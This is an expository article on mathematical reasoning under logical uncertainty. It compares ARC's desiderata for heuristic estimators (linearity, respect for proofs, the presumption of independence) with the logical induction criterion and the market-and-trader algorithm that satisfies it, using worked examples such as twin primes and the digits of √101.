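# Desiderata for heuristic estimators compared with the logical induction criterion

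## Estimating a mathematical quantity without a proof

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, which may fall short of proof, and returns a best guess of the expression's value. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) listed conditions (desiderata) that a good estimator should satisfy, and wrote that they knew of no algorithm that satisfies them all. Six years earlier, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published the logical induction criterion. A sequence of probabilities for mathematical statements meets this criterion if no efficient trader can exploit the probabilities when they are used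 as market prices, and a computable algorithm that meets it is known. Both proposals concern reasonable belief about mathematics without proof, but it is not obvious how much their requirements overlap, or whether a single system could satisfy both.

### Being unsure of a fixed number

Let N be one billion, and consider how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N. The answer is fixed, but nobody knows it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* to show how good an estimate can be without a proof. By the prime number theorem, which gives the density of primes among large integers, roughly one in a billion integers near e^N is prime, so an interval of a trillion integers should contain about 1000 primes. They are quite confident that the true count lies between 500 and 2000, barring some undiscovered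 regularity in the primes. Proving even that loose range might require a brute-force search too long for any computer.

Mathematicians often hold beliefs of this kind. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the AI model Claude, and that the conclusion did not surprise other mathematicians. Most had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true.

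Ordinary probability theory, the usual tool for quantifying uncertainty, does not cover uncertainty about a fixed mathematical quantity. It starts from a set of possible outcomes, and a random quantity is one whose value varies from outcome to outcome. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 in every outcome, so the theory gives "the digit is 5" probability 1 and gives the other nine digits probability 0. The rules for assigning probabilities to sentences create the same problem. If A logically implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has found yet.

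Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. It does little harm with dice or opinion polls, where the logic is easy and the facts are hard to get. With the digits of √101, only the logic is in doubt. Someone without a calculator who treats all ten digits as equally likely is being reasonable by everyday standards, but their probabilities are incoherent under the theory. Conditional probability does not help, because "the digit is 5" already had probability 1, so conditioning on it changes nothing.

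The subjectivist reading of probability, in which a probability is a particular observer's degree of belief, does carry over. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it in the 2024 paper with a coin. Someone draws the coin's bias p at random between 0 and 1, then flips the coin. An observer who knows only this procedure should put the chance of heads at 1/2. An observer who knows p should say p, and one who saw the coin land should say 0 or 1. All of them are assigning a probability to the same settled fact, since the coin has already landed. Christiano and colleagues propose treating calculation like looking at the coin. An observer who has done some computations, but not the one that would settle the matter, has a best guess given those computations.

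### What goes in and what comes out

A proof verifier is a program that takes a formal statement and a purported proof and checks whether the proof settles the statement. The version that Christiano and colleagues set out in 2022 outputs "true" if the text proves the statement, "false" if it disproves it, and a question mark if it does neither. A heuristic estimator similarly takes a formal expression Y that defines a real number and a set Π of arguments π₁, …, πₘ in some formal language. Its output is a number, written G(Y | Π), where G stands for "guesser". Unlike the verifier, it has no question-mark output and must return a number even when Π is empty. Estimating the probability of a statement is a special case in which Y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

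Like a proof verifier, the estimator does not look for arguments, so its output is only as sophisticated as the arguments it is given. One valid proof settles a question for good, but the estimator needs a set of arguments because a new consideration can overturn a heuristic argument. If Alice has a reason to think a statement is true and Bob has a reason to think it is false, the estimator must combine the two reasons into one number.

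The 2024 paper gives the example of Y, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no information about a digit, each value from 0 to 9 seems equally likely, so the average is 4.5. Suppose someone then supplies proofs of the digits one at a time.

| Digits proved | Calculation | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| √101 (a 5) | 5 + 19 × 4.5 | 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 (a 5 and a 4) | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 | 90 |
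| all twenty | 5 + 4 + 1 + 9 + … + 0 + 2 + 1 | 78 |

The first proof takes only two multiplications, which show that 10.049875² < 101 < 10.049876². A weaker argument can also change the estimate. If it shows only that 10.049875² < 101 < 10.049879², the sixth digit must be 5, 6, 7 or 8 (the paper prints "seventh" here, evidently a slip), so the estimate for that digit rises to 6.5 and the estimate of Y to 92. The estimates do not approach the right answer, 78, steadily. After the fourth digit, a 9, the estimate of Y is 91, which is farther from 78 than the estimate with no arguments.

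It is easy to write an algorithm with these inputs and this output. Christiano and colleagues illustrated this in 2022 with a bad one that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds on Y and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything further about them. The tightest provable bounds on AB are then 0 and 1, so the algorithm returns 1/2, where a sensible guess would be 1/4. It also returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The four estimates add up to 2, but the products must add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the others equal 0.

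### The presumption of independence

The sensible guess of 1/4 came from multiplying 1/2 by 1/2. Christiano and colleagues at ARC call the principle behind it the presumption of independence, which is to estimate a product as the product of the estimates of its factors until some argument shows that the factors are connected. They don't claim the principle is new. Their presentation follows a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, who called it the "basic heuristic" and used twin primes as an example.

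Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. We can estimate how many pairs there are up to N using the prime number theorem. By this theorem, a random integer x up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, and x + 2 has about the same chance. Finding the chance that both are prime is extremely hard, so we presume independence and multiply. This gives a chance of 1/ln²N for each x, and N/ln²N pairs in all. The estimate grows without limit as N grows, so it also supports the twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are infinitely many such pairs.

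The estimate can be off for two reasons. One is chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the method predicts about one twin pair, but there are four, beginning with 10,007 and 10,009. The other is that the estimate ignores a connection between x and x + 2. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. For two unrelated integers, the probability that neither is divisible by 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For x and x + 2 it is only 1/3, because x must leave remainder 2 on division by 3, so the estimate drops by a quarter. Divisibility by 5 lowers it by another sixteenth. The corrections for larger primes shrink quickly, and all the corrections together give an estimate about 30 per cent above N/ln²N.

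The same first step gives a badly wrong estimate for pairs (x, x + 1). It again gives N/ln²N, which would imply infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes. But one of any two neighbouring integers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The correction for divisibility by 2, which doubled the estimate for twin primes, multiplies this one by zero. The first estimate was reasonable as a starting point, but it was what the authors call defeasible, meaning that a further argument could overturn it.

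Without a proof, nobody can exclude the possibility that something similar happens to the twin primes. Alphonse de Polignac posed the conjecture in its current form in 1849, according to Quanta Magazine's *Big Question About Primes Proved in Small Number Systems* (2019), and it was still unproved in September 2026. Mathematicians have proved that some fixed gap between primes recurs infinitely often, and Chip's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) traces the record for that gap. Yitang Zhang's bound of 70 million in 2013 came down to 246 within a year and stayed there for twelve. In the summer of 2026 a mathematician named Stadlmann lowered it to 240, the company Axiom Math used Stadlmann's ideas to reach 212, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 186, while the conjecture requires a bound of 2. The heuristic estimate took a few lines. This contrast is typical,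 because an estimate has to reflect only the structure that someone has noticed, while a proof has to rule out every other correlation or coincidence.

The method also works outside number theory. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns an input into 256 bits that look random, and the method can estimate the chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros. If one treats the inputs to each internal operation as independent, the output bits are unbiased. If one also treats the output bits as independent, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, and the chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs does so is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a heuristic argument that convinced them for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking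 the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard the person judging the arguments can be generous.

A less successful example appears in Wu (2025), *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard thesis that grew out of a stay at ARC. A completed Sudoku grid has 81 cells and 27 constraints, one for each row, column and 3 × 3 box. If one fills the cells at random and treats the constraints as independent, the expected number of valid grids is about 0.00003, which is absurd because valid grids exist. If one instead starts from grids in which every box is already correct and presumes independence only for the rows and columns, the estimate rises to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. Accounting for the boxes improves the estimate by a factor of several hundred million, but the result is still too small by a factor of more than 10¹⁷ because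 it leaves out strong dependencies among the row and column constraints.

### Deduction and induction

All of these estimates, good and bad, start from a definition and work towards its consequences, which matters for the comparison with logical induction. ARC's researchers call such reasoning deductive, and contrast it with inductive reasoning, which extrapolates from observed cases to others. (Proof by mathematical induction, despite the name, is deductive in this sense.) Wu gives Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, as an example with both kinds of support. The inductive support is that computers have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and the deductive support comes from the density of the primes.

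Deductive and inductive estimates can differ widely, as the square-root digits show. Suppose someone has computed the first seven, which are 5, 4, 1, 9, 0, 0 and 0. A deductive estimate keeps 4.5 for each of the other thirteen, because the proof that one digit is 0 contains no reason for the next one to be small. The total is 19 + 13 × 4.5 = 77.5. The crudest inductive estimate extends the average so far, about 2.7, to all twenty digits, which gives about 54. The true sum is 78. The three zeros were a coincidence, and the deductive estimate correctly did not extrapolate from them.

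A strictly deductive estimate can also be wrong. Suppose a sum has a million terms, each 0 or 1, whose definitions are too tangled to analyse. Someone computes a thousand of them, picked at random, and 700 turn out to be 1. A strictly deductive estimate counts those 700 and leaves each of the other 999,000 terms at 1/2, which gives 700 + 999,000 × 1/2 = 500,200. A statistician would estimate about 700,000 and would almost certainly be much closer. The deductive estimate changes only when somebody finds the reason for the surplus of 1s in the definitions and supplies it as an argument.

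Wu grants that inductive arguments are often more convincing than deductive ones, particularly when one can prove a bound on their likely error. Deductive arguments are attractive because they seem to capture why a statement is true. Wu illustrates the difference with a logical circuit, placing its definition at the top, structural facts about it in the middle and its outputs on particular inputs at the bottom. Deduction works down from the definition, while induction works up from the outputs. This illustration does not define the distinction, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot make it precise.

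"Formalizing the presumption of independence" (2022) groups logical induction with three earlier schemes for assigning probabilities to sentences of logic, and describes all four as mainly concerned with coherence conditions and inductive reasoning. Inductive reasoning here means that a reasoner who has observed φ(1), φ(2), …, φ(n − 1) eventually predicts φ(n) successfully. The density argument for twin primes would not, by itself, change the probability that such a system gives the conjecture. The system would come to trust heuristic arguments only after they had built up a record of good predictions. The paper adds that human mathematicians are in much the same position, since they have seen these arguments work well but have no formal account of them. It concludes that theories of inductive reasoning may help set the standard for judging an estimator but are not good estimators themselves.

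A system that learns from experience which arguments predict well might eventually give much the same estimates as one built to follow good arguments from the start. They differ most clearly in how they respond to the first argument of a new kind, when the learning system has no experience with such arguments.

### The conditions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in deductive estimates mainly because of neural networks. Its *Research update*, a post about the 2024 paper, explains that observing a network on some inputs may reveal little about its behaviour on others, and that ARC's researchers consider tight proofs about large networks out of reach. A heuristic argument could use the network's internal structure, as a proof would, without having to be certain or even understandable to a person.

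The 2022 paper proposes six conditions for an estimator.

- The estimate of a constant is that constant, so G(c | Π) = c.
- Linearity requires the estimate of aX + bY to equal a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Respect for proofs means that one can turn a proof of Y ≥ 0 into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at 0 or above, whatever other arguments come with it.
- An argument that is irrelevant to Y leaves the estimate of Y where it was.
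- Repeating the arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
- By the presumption of independence, the estimate of XY is the product of the separate estimates unless some argument gives a reason to think X and Y related.

The conditions on irrelevance and independence are informal, since nobody has said exactly what makes an argument irrelevant or what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues added three more conditions, each meant to express the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

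- Iterated estimation says that the estimate, from fewer arguments, of what the estimate from more arguments will be equals the present estimate: G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π.
- Error orthogonality says that if one multiplies the error in an estimate by any estimate from the same arguments or fewer, the estimator's own estimate of the product is 0.
- X-accuracy, which ARC explored and then rejected as a way to formalize the principle, says that over a stated distribution of expressions the error times a predictor X averages to zero.

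ARC has since added a demand about performance, that an estimator do at least as well as random sampling.

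## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

ARC's researchers wrote down their conditions first and are still looking for an algorithm that meets them. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) also started from a list of seventeen properties that philosophers and computer scientists had asked of anyone who reasons about mathematics under uncertainty. But they built their proposal on only two: a computer should be able to work out the probabilities, and it should be hard in practice to win money by betting against them. Ten of the other properties follow as theorems.

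The betting condition weakens an older requirement, that a person's probabilities not leave them open to a Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair by the person's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to defend probability theory in works published in the 1930s, since only people whose probabilities break the theory's rules are open to one.

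In mathematics this standard is far too strict. Someone who thinks all ten values equally likely for the sixth decimal digit of √101 will sell a ticket for 10 cents that pays a dollar if the digit is 5. A bookmaker who has confirmed with two multiplications that the digit is 5 will buy it. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a person can avoid every such loss only by being logically omniscient. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only bookmakers whose strategies a fast algorithm could produce, and object only to losses that can grow without limit.

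### The parts of the definition

A deductive process is a computable procedure that publishes a finite list of theorems each day and never withdraws one. The lists are written D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a shared database to which mathematicians add machine-checked proofs.

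A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n of one share in the sentence φ, and a share is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Whoever runs the market has to buy and sell at the listed prices, so a price of 0.75 works like a probability of 75 per cent. The prices don't have to meet any other condition, so even a bad sequence, such as one that prices every sentence at 0.50 every day, is a market.

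Some shares will never pay out, because the axioms settle neither the sentence nor its negation. The definition therefore uses worlds to value shares. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is consistent with the theorems of day n if it makes them all true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". This test is weak because it ignores the meaning of "for every" and "there is". On day 1, some consistent worlds have 7 as the sixth decimal digit of √101, and they remain consistent until the deductive process publishes enough theorems to exclude them. Because the test is so weak, a computer can apply it to any finite set of sentences using truth tables.

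A trader is a strategy that produces, for each day, a finite list of sentences and a formula for the number of shares to buy in each. The formula may use the prices of that day and of all earlier days, and a negative result means selling. If ξᵢ is the number of shares of φᵢ, the whole trade on day n is

Tₙ = ξ₁(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

The trade's value in a particular world is what results from replacing each φᵢ with 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is false.

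Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that applies basic arithmetic and treats Goldbach's conjecture as overpriced. It buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.90 each, and sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at $0.05 each and one of Goldbach's conjecture at $0.98. The net cost is $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. There are four kinds of world to consider.

| World | Value of the shares | Net gain |
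|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach false | 4 | 1.53 |
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach true | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.53 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach false | −3 | −5.47 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach true | −3 − 1 = −4 | −6.47 |

Once the deductive process outputs "1 + 1 = 2", the last two rows no longer count, and the trader is ahead in every remaining world.

For each day n, one adds up all the trader's trades so far and values the total in every world consistent with Dₙ. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor. "Efficiently computable" means that a program can write out the trading formulas for day n in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction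 for mathematicians, gives essentially the same definition as one answer to the question of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

### Buying a sentence and its negation

Suppose a market prices φ at $0.50 and its negation ¬φ at $0.40 every day. Each day, a trader buys one share of each for a total of $0.90. Exactly one of the two is true in every consistent world, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains $0.10 a day. Its gains have no upper limit and it never loses anything, so it exploits the market. The trader doesn't need to know whether φ is true or what φ is about, and the gains count even if nobody ever proves or disproves φ.

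A slightly better trader profits whether the prices add up to less or more than 1. If p and q are the prices of φ and ¬φ, it buys 1 − p − q shares of each, so it sells when the prices add up to more than 1. Each day it gains (1 − p − q)², whether φ is true or false. With the prices above, that is only 0.01 a day, but the total grows without limit if they persist. A logical inductor has to keep this trader's total gain finite, so the gap between p + q and 1 must shrink to zero over time.

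The gap between the sum of the prices and 1 doesn't have to shrink soon. If the prices add up to 0.90 for the first million days and to exactly 1 from then on, the trader ends up with 10,000 dollars and gains nothing more. The criterion permits this because the total is finite.

To exploit the market, a trader must have limited possible losses as well as unlimited possible gains. Suppose a trader buys a share of Goldbach's conjecture every day at 0.98 dollars. It gains 0.02 dollars a day in worlds where the conjecture is true and loses 0.98 dollars a day in the others. Until the deductive process rules out one kind of world, the trader's possible losses grow along with its possible gains, so it isn't exploiting the market. If the deductive process publishes a proof of the conjecture on day 1000 and the price stays at 0.98 dollars, the possible losses stop growing at about 980 dollars while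 the gains continue forever, so the trader does exploit the market.

A trader can also exploit a market without a sure gain. Suppose nobody can disprove φ, and its price is 1/2 on the first day and halves every day after that. A trader who buys one share a day spends less than a dollar in total. After a thousand days the trader owns a thousand shares, worth a thousand dollars in any world where φ is true. The criterion forbids this too, so a logical inductor's price for such a sentence never converges to 0.

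Under this part of the definition, prices that never change fail the criterion, even if they are the prices that a logical inductor converges to, posted every day from the start. Take m sentences for which the axioms allow all 2ᵐ combinations of true and false. Exactly one combination holds in each world. If the prices of the combinations don't add up to 1, a trader like the one above can exploit the market. If they do, at least one combination costs no more than 1/2ᵐ, and a dollar buys at least 2ᵐ shares of it.

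A trader can therefore go through the combinations one a day, for larger and larger m, buying up to 2ᵐ shares of each one that is cheap enough and selling them back the next day at the same price. It never has more than a dollar or two at stake, but there is no limit to what its shares could be worth in some world on the day it holds them. The trader never realizes these gains, and one may doubt that a criterion of good reasoning should forbid them. But the current criterion does, so it constrains how prices move as well as what they converge to.

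### Why the traders need limits

The number of shares a trader buys has to depend continuously on the prices, so that a small enough change in a price makes only a small change in the trade. Otherwise there may be no prices that prevent the trader from profiting. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when the price of χ today is below 0.50. (Self-referential sentences of this kind exist, by a construction due to Gödel.) Suppose a trader buys one share of χ if the price is below 0.50 and sells one share otherwise. The trader then buys only when χ is true and sells only when χ is false, so it profits at every price and whoever runs the market cannot avoid a loss.

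A continuous trader has to switch gradually from buying to selling. It might buy a full share at 0.49 or less, sell a full share at 0.51 or more, and buy (0.50 − p)/0.01 shares in between, where a negative number means selling. It does not trade at 0.50, so that price is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity rule as letting traders see prices only to finite precision. To enforce the rule, they allow only formulas built from prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking a maximum, and a form of division that stays bounded as the divisor approaches zero.

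Traders' computing time must also be limited, as sentences like χ show. Let χₙ be true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.50. The market is computable, so a trader with enough time can run the market's program before trading to find the price, and therefore whether χₙ is true. It buys if χₙ is true and sells if it is false, gaining at least 0.50 either way. If it waits for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, its possible loss never exceeds 0.50. Continuity doesn't stop this trader, because it calculates the price itself and its order doesn't depend on the listed one. So every computable market has a computable trader that exploits it, and a market can be safe only from traders that are too slow to reproduce its calculations.

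Polynomial time is just a convenient limit on the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a stricter limit would give a "dumber" inductor that runs faster. A looser limit needs no new algorithm. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* proves that if one keeps only days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on of an ordinary logical inductor, the prices on those days resist even exponential-time traders. The n-th of these days is day 2^(2ⁿ), and time polynomial in that number is more than exponential in n, so the original inductor already had to resist these traders.

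### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor by constructing one. Their algorithm simulates all the efficient traders, merges them into one, and sets each day's prices so that the merged trader can gain almost nothing.

The algorithm begins by listing the traders. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and uses the polynomial as a time limit. If a program has not produced a valid set of trading formulas for day n within that limit, it makes no trade that day. The resulting list includes every efficient trader.

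Next, the algorithm gives each trader a budget, because a trader with unlimited losses could cause the merged trader to lose without limit too. Suppose a trader with a budget of 10 dollars is already down 7 in some consistent world, and today's trade could lose another 6 there. Only 3 dollars are left, so the algorithm halves the trade. It makes this calculation for every consistent world and applies the largest reduction. An exploiting trader has limited losses by definition, so some budget is large enough to leave its trades unchanged. That budget isn't known in advance, so the algorithm runs each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on.

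The merged trader, which the paper calls the trading firm, is a weighted sum of all these copies. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ and joins the firm on day k. Since that copy can lose at most b dollars, the firm can lose at most the sum of b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ over all k and b, which is 2 dollars. If one copy makes unlimited gains, the firm receives a fixed fraction of them. For example, trader 10 with a budget of 5 dollars has a weight of 1/32,768, so when it has gained a million dollars, the firm has gained about 30 dollars from it and lost at most 2 dollars on everything else. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, and the algorithm only has to prevent the firm from exploiting it.

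The last step is to choose the day's prices. The firm's orders are a continuous function of these prices, which haven't been set yet. Suppose a rule takes a trial price list and raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. This rule is a continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one price list unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it at a price of 1, or sells it at a price of 0. Nobody can profit from paying a full dollar for a share or from giving one away, so the firm gains nothing in any world.

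For example, suppose the firm has just two traders trading φ. One has weight 1/4 and orders 0.60 − p shares at price p, and the other has weight 1/8 and orders 0.20 − p. Their weighted orders cancel at p = 7/15 (about 0.47), the average of 0.60 and 0.20 with the first counted twice. At that price the firm makes no net trade, though the first trader in effect buys from the second. If sentences like φ keep turning out to be true, the second trader runs through its budget, and the market learns to price such sentences closer to 0.60.

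Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point, and the exact prices may be irrational. The algorithm therefore tries lists of rational prices, one after another, until it finds one at which the firm can gain no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. These amounts add up to at most a dollar in total, so the firm never exploits the market, and therefore neither does any efficient trader.

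The idea of choosing predictions to defeat a known opponent is older than the logical induction paper. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a survey, traces it to 2005 work by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, which treats prediction as a game and derives forecasts that score well whatever happens. The survey uses the method to get simple algorithms for calibration, combining expert advice and estimating quantiles, all problems in which outcomes arrive one after another. Logical induction applies a similar idea to all the sentences of a formal language at once, many of which will never have an outcome.

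### Running time and waiting time

The algorithm is computable because each day's calculation eventually finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, which they say depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers, but they call it "abysmal". The algorithm searches blindly for prices and has to check each candidate list against every relevant assignment of true and false. Fifty independent sentences already have about 10¹⁵ such assignments. They compare the algorithm to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method for predicting sequences that is uncomputable but has influenced practical methods.

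The other difficulty, which a faster computer would not remove, is that nobody can know how long to wait. Suppose a computable rule gave, for each sentence φ and each margin ε, a day after which the price of φ is always above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. One could then decide whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a margin ε and a day, later than the day the rule gives for that margin, on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, only the second succeeds, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of an unprovable sentence, so the price settles somewhere below 1. But no algorithm can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe computations, so there is no such rule. This result applies to every logical inductor over such a theory, however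 efficient.

The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market is a logical inductor. This is because trades on finitely many days can gain or lose only a finite amount. One could set a logical inductor's prices to 1 for every sentence and its negation on the first billion days, and it would still be a logical inductor.

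The guarantees about speed concern sequences of sentences. Suppose a fast program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, whose proofs may be very long. Then the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the deductive process won't prove φₙ until much later. After some point, each φₙ has a price near 1 by day n, and the delay between day n and the proof can keep growing. The theorem doesn't specify where that point is.

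*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) avoids the long wait by setting a much weaker requirement. It measures how consistent a language model's probabilities are over a finite set of statements whose logical relations are known. The score is the largest gain that a trader can guarantee from a single round of bets totaling at most one share. With φ at 0.50 and ¬φ at 0.40, the best bet is half a share of each, which costs 0.45 and pays 0.50, so the score is 0.05. The paper also requires a model to give a statement the same probability however the question is phrased. These tests evaluate one set of probabilities at one moment, which the logical induction criterion never does. But the score counts only guaranteed gains, and it does not reward a model for learning patterns that nobody has proved.

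### One demand on a sequence, several demands on outputs

ARC's conditions for estimators are more like this one-round test. If an estimator, given the same arguments, returns 2 for X, 2 for Y and 5 for X + Y, it has violated linearity, whatever it returns later. (The rejected condition, X-accuracy, is an exception because it concerns an average.) By contrast, no finite record of prices can show whether a market meets the logical induction criterion.

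Each condition on estimators needs its own defence, and someone could accept linearity while rejecting the presumption of independence, whereas the properties of logical inductors all follow from the single demand about exploitation. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues treat this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, much as Dutch book arguments support probability theory. The properties share the weakness that they hold in the limit or after some unknown day, and Garrabrant and colleagues accept that readers may disagree about whether that is enough.

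Five of the seventeen properties remain, and the algorithm lacks three of them. The first is that someone who checks more and more instances of a general statement, and eventually all of them, should become certain of it. No computable method can have this property and also have consistent beliefs in the limit. The algorithm is also inefficient, and it cannot concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. *Logical Induction* describes it as unclear whether the algorithm has the other two properties, which concern reasoning from false assumptions and giving new theories credit for old evidence.

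Andrew Critch, a co-author, makes a related point in slides for a talk on *Logical Induction*: a reasoner can avoid exploitation without built-in consistency rules, as long as it learns to imitate them. The algorithm has no rule that the probabilities of φ and ¬φ must add up to 1. Their sum approaches 1 because some trader would otherwise keep profiting. A linear estimator, by contrast, must satisfy linearity from its first output. The slides also include a table of the minimal conditions behind each theory of rationality, which lists the axioms for probability theory and three question marks for logical uncertainty.

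The average of two linear estimators is linear, but the average of two logical inductors can fail the logical induction criterion, because the criterion applies to a market as a whole. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* shows this with an ordinary logical inductor and sentences χₙ, each of which is true exactly when this market prices it below 0.50 on day n. The market's prices for these sentences approach 0.50. A second logical inductor, built to withstand slower and more powerful traders, can compute the first one's prices, so its prices approach 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. The averages are close to 0.75 for the true sentences and 0.25 for the false ones. A simple trader can buy whenever the average is above 0.50 and sell whenever it is below, gaining about 0.25 each time.

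The two systems also take different inputs, since an estimator receives arguments and a logical inductor receives only theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's input as a stream of messages such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", with numbers standing for sentences. A heuristic argument can affect the prices only if some trader on the list happens to bet in line with it and makes money. In the 2017 paper they concede that how their algorithm updates its probabilities is "not very transparent", and they leave open whether anyone could find principles for the individual steps.

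## Linearity and respect for proofs, exactly and in the limit

Logical inductors satisfy counterparts of ARC's conditions on constants, sums and proofs, but only in the limit. ARC's conditions are that G(c | Π) = c, that G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π), and that a proof of Y ≥ 0 yields an argument π such that G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π.

The first condition covers only numbers written out explicitly. Christiano and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that an estimator that meets this condition must return 2 for the expression 2, but need not return 4 for 2 · 2 unless someone supplies the multiplication.

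Linearity and respect for proofs together imply that two quantities get the same estimate once the estimator is given a proof that they are equal. A proof that X = Y yields two arguments, one showing that X − Y ≥ 0 and the other that Y − X ≥ 0. If Π contains both, then respect for proofs makes G(X − Y | Π) and G(Y − X | Π) both at least 0. By linearity, the first is G(X | Π) − G(Y | Π) and the second is its negative. Both can be at least 0 only if they are 0, so G(X | Π) = G(Y | Π). With X = 2 · 2 and Y = 4, the estimate of 2 · 2 becomes 4.

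The same reasoning shows that a proof of ℓ ≤ Y ≤ h keeps the estimate of Y between ℓ and h. An estimator can still revise everything else, but no later argument can undo these results, because the third condition applies to every Π that contains the proofs.

### Two estimators that fail

The midpoint estimator, which averages the tightest proved bounds, respects proofs. Once someone has proved that Y ≥ 0, the midpoint cannot fall below 0. But it fails the other two conditions. Without any bounds it returns 0 for every expression, including the constant 2. It also breaks linearity. Its estimates for the four products of A or 1 − A with B or 1 − B add up to 2, but it returns 1 for their sum once someone supplies the short proof that the sum is 1. This happens because it uses the bounds on one expression at a time and leaves out facts that link several expressions.

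Cumulant propagation, from Christiano and colleagues' 2022 paper, has the opposite fault. According to the paper, it meets all six original conditions except respect for proofs. It estimates the average output of an arithmetic circuit, which is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, when the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The simplest version of the method estimates a mean for each step of the circuit. The mean of a sum is exactly the sum of the means. For a product, the method assumes the factors are independent and multiplies their means. For example, in (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are inputs, the factors have means 0 and 1, so the estimate is 0. The true mean is 1, because z₂ appears in both factors and z₂² has mean 1.

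A better version also tracks covariances. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so adding it to the product of the averages gives the exact average of the product. The two factors above have covariance 1, so the estimate becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

Later steps of the circuit may require the covariance of a product XY with a third quantity Z, which depends on how all three vary together. The method assumes no three-way interaction beyond what the pairs account for, so it estimates this covariance as the mean of Y times Cov(X, Z) plus the mean of X times Cov(Y, Z). The full method extends this to larger groups using cumulants, which measure the part of an interaction that smaller groups leave unexplained. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance.

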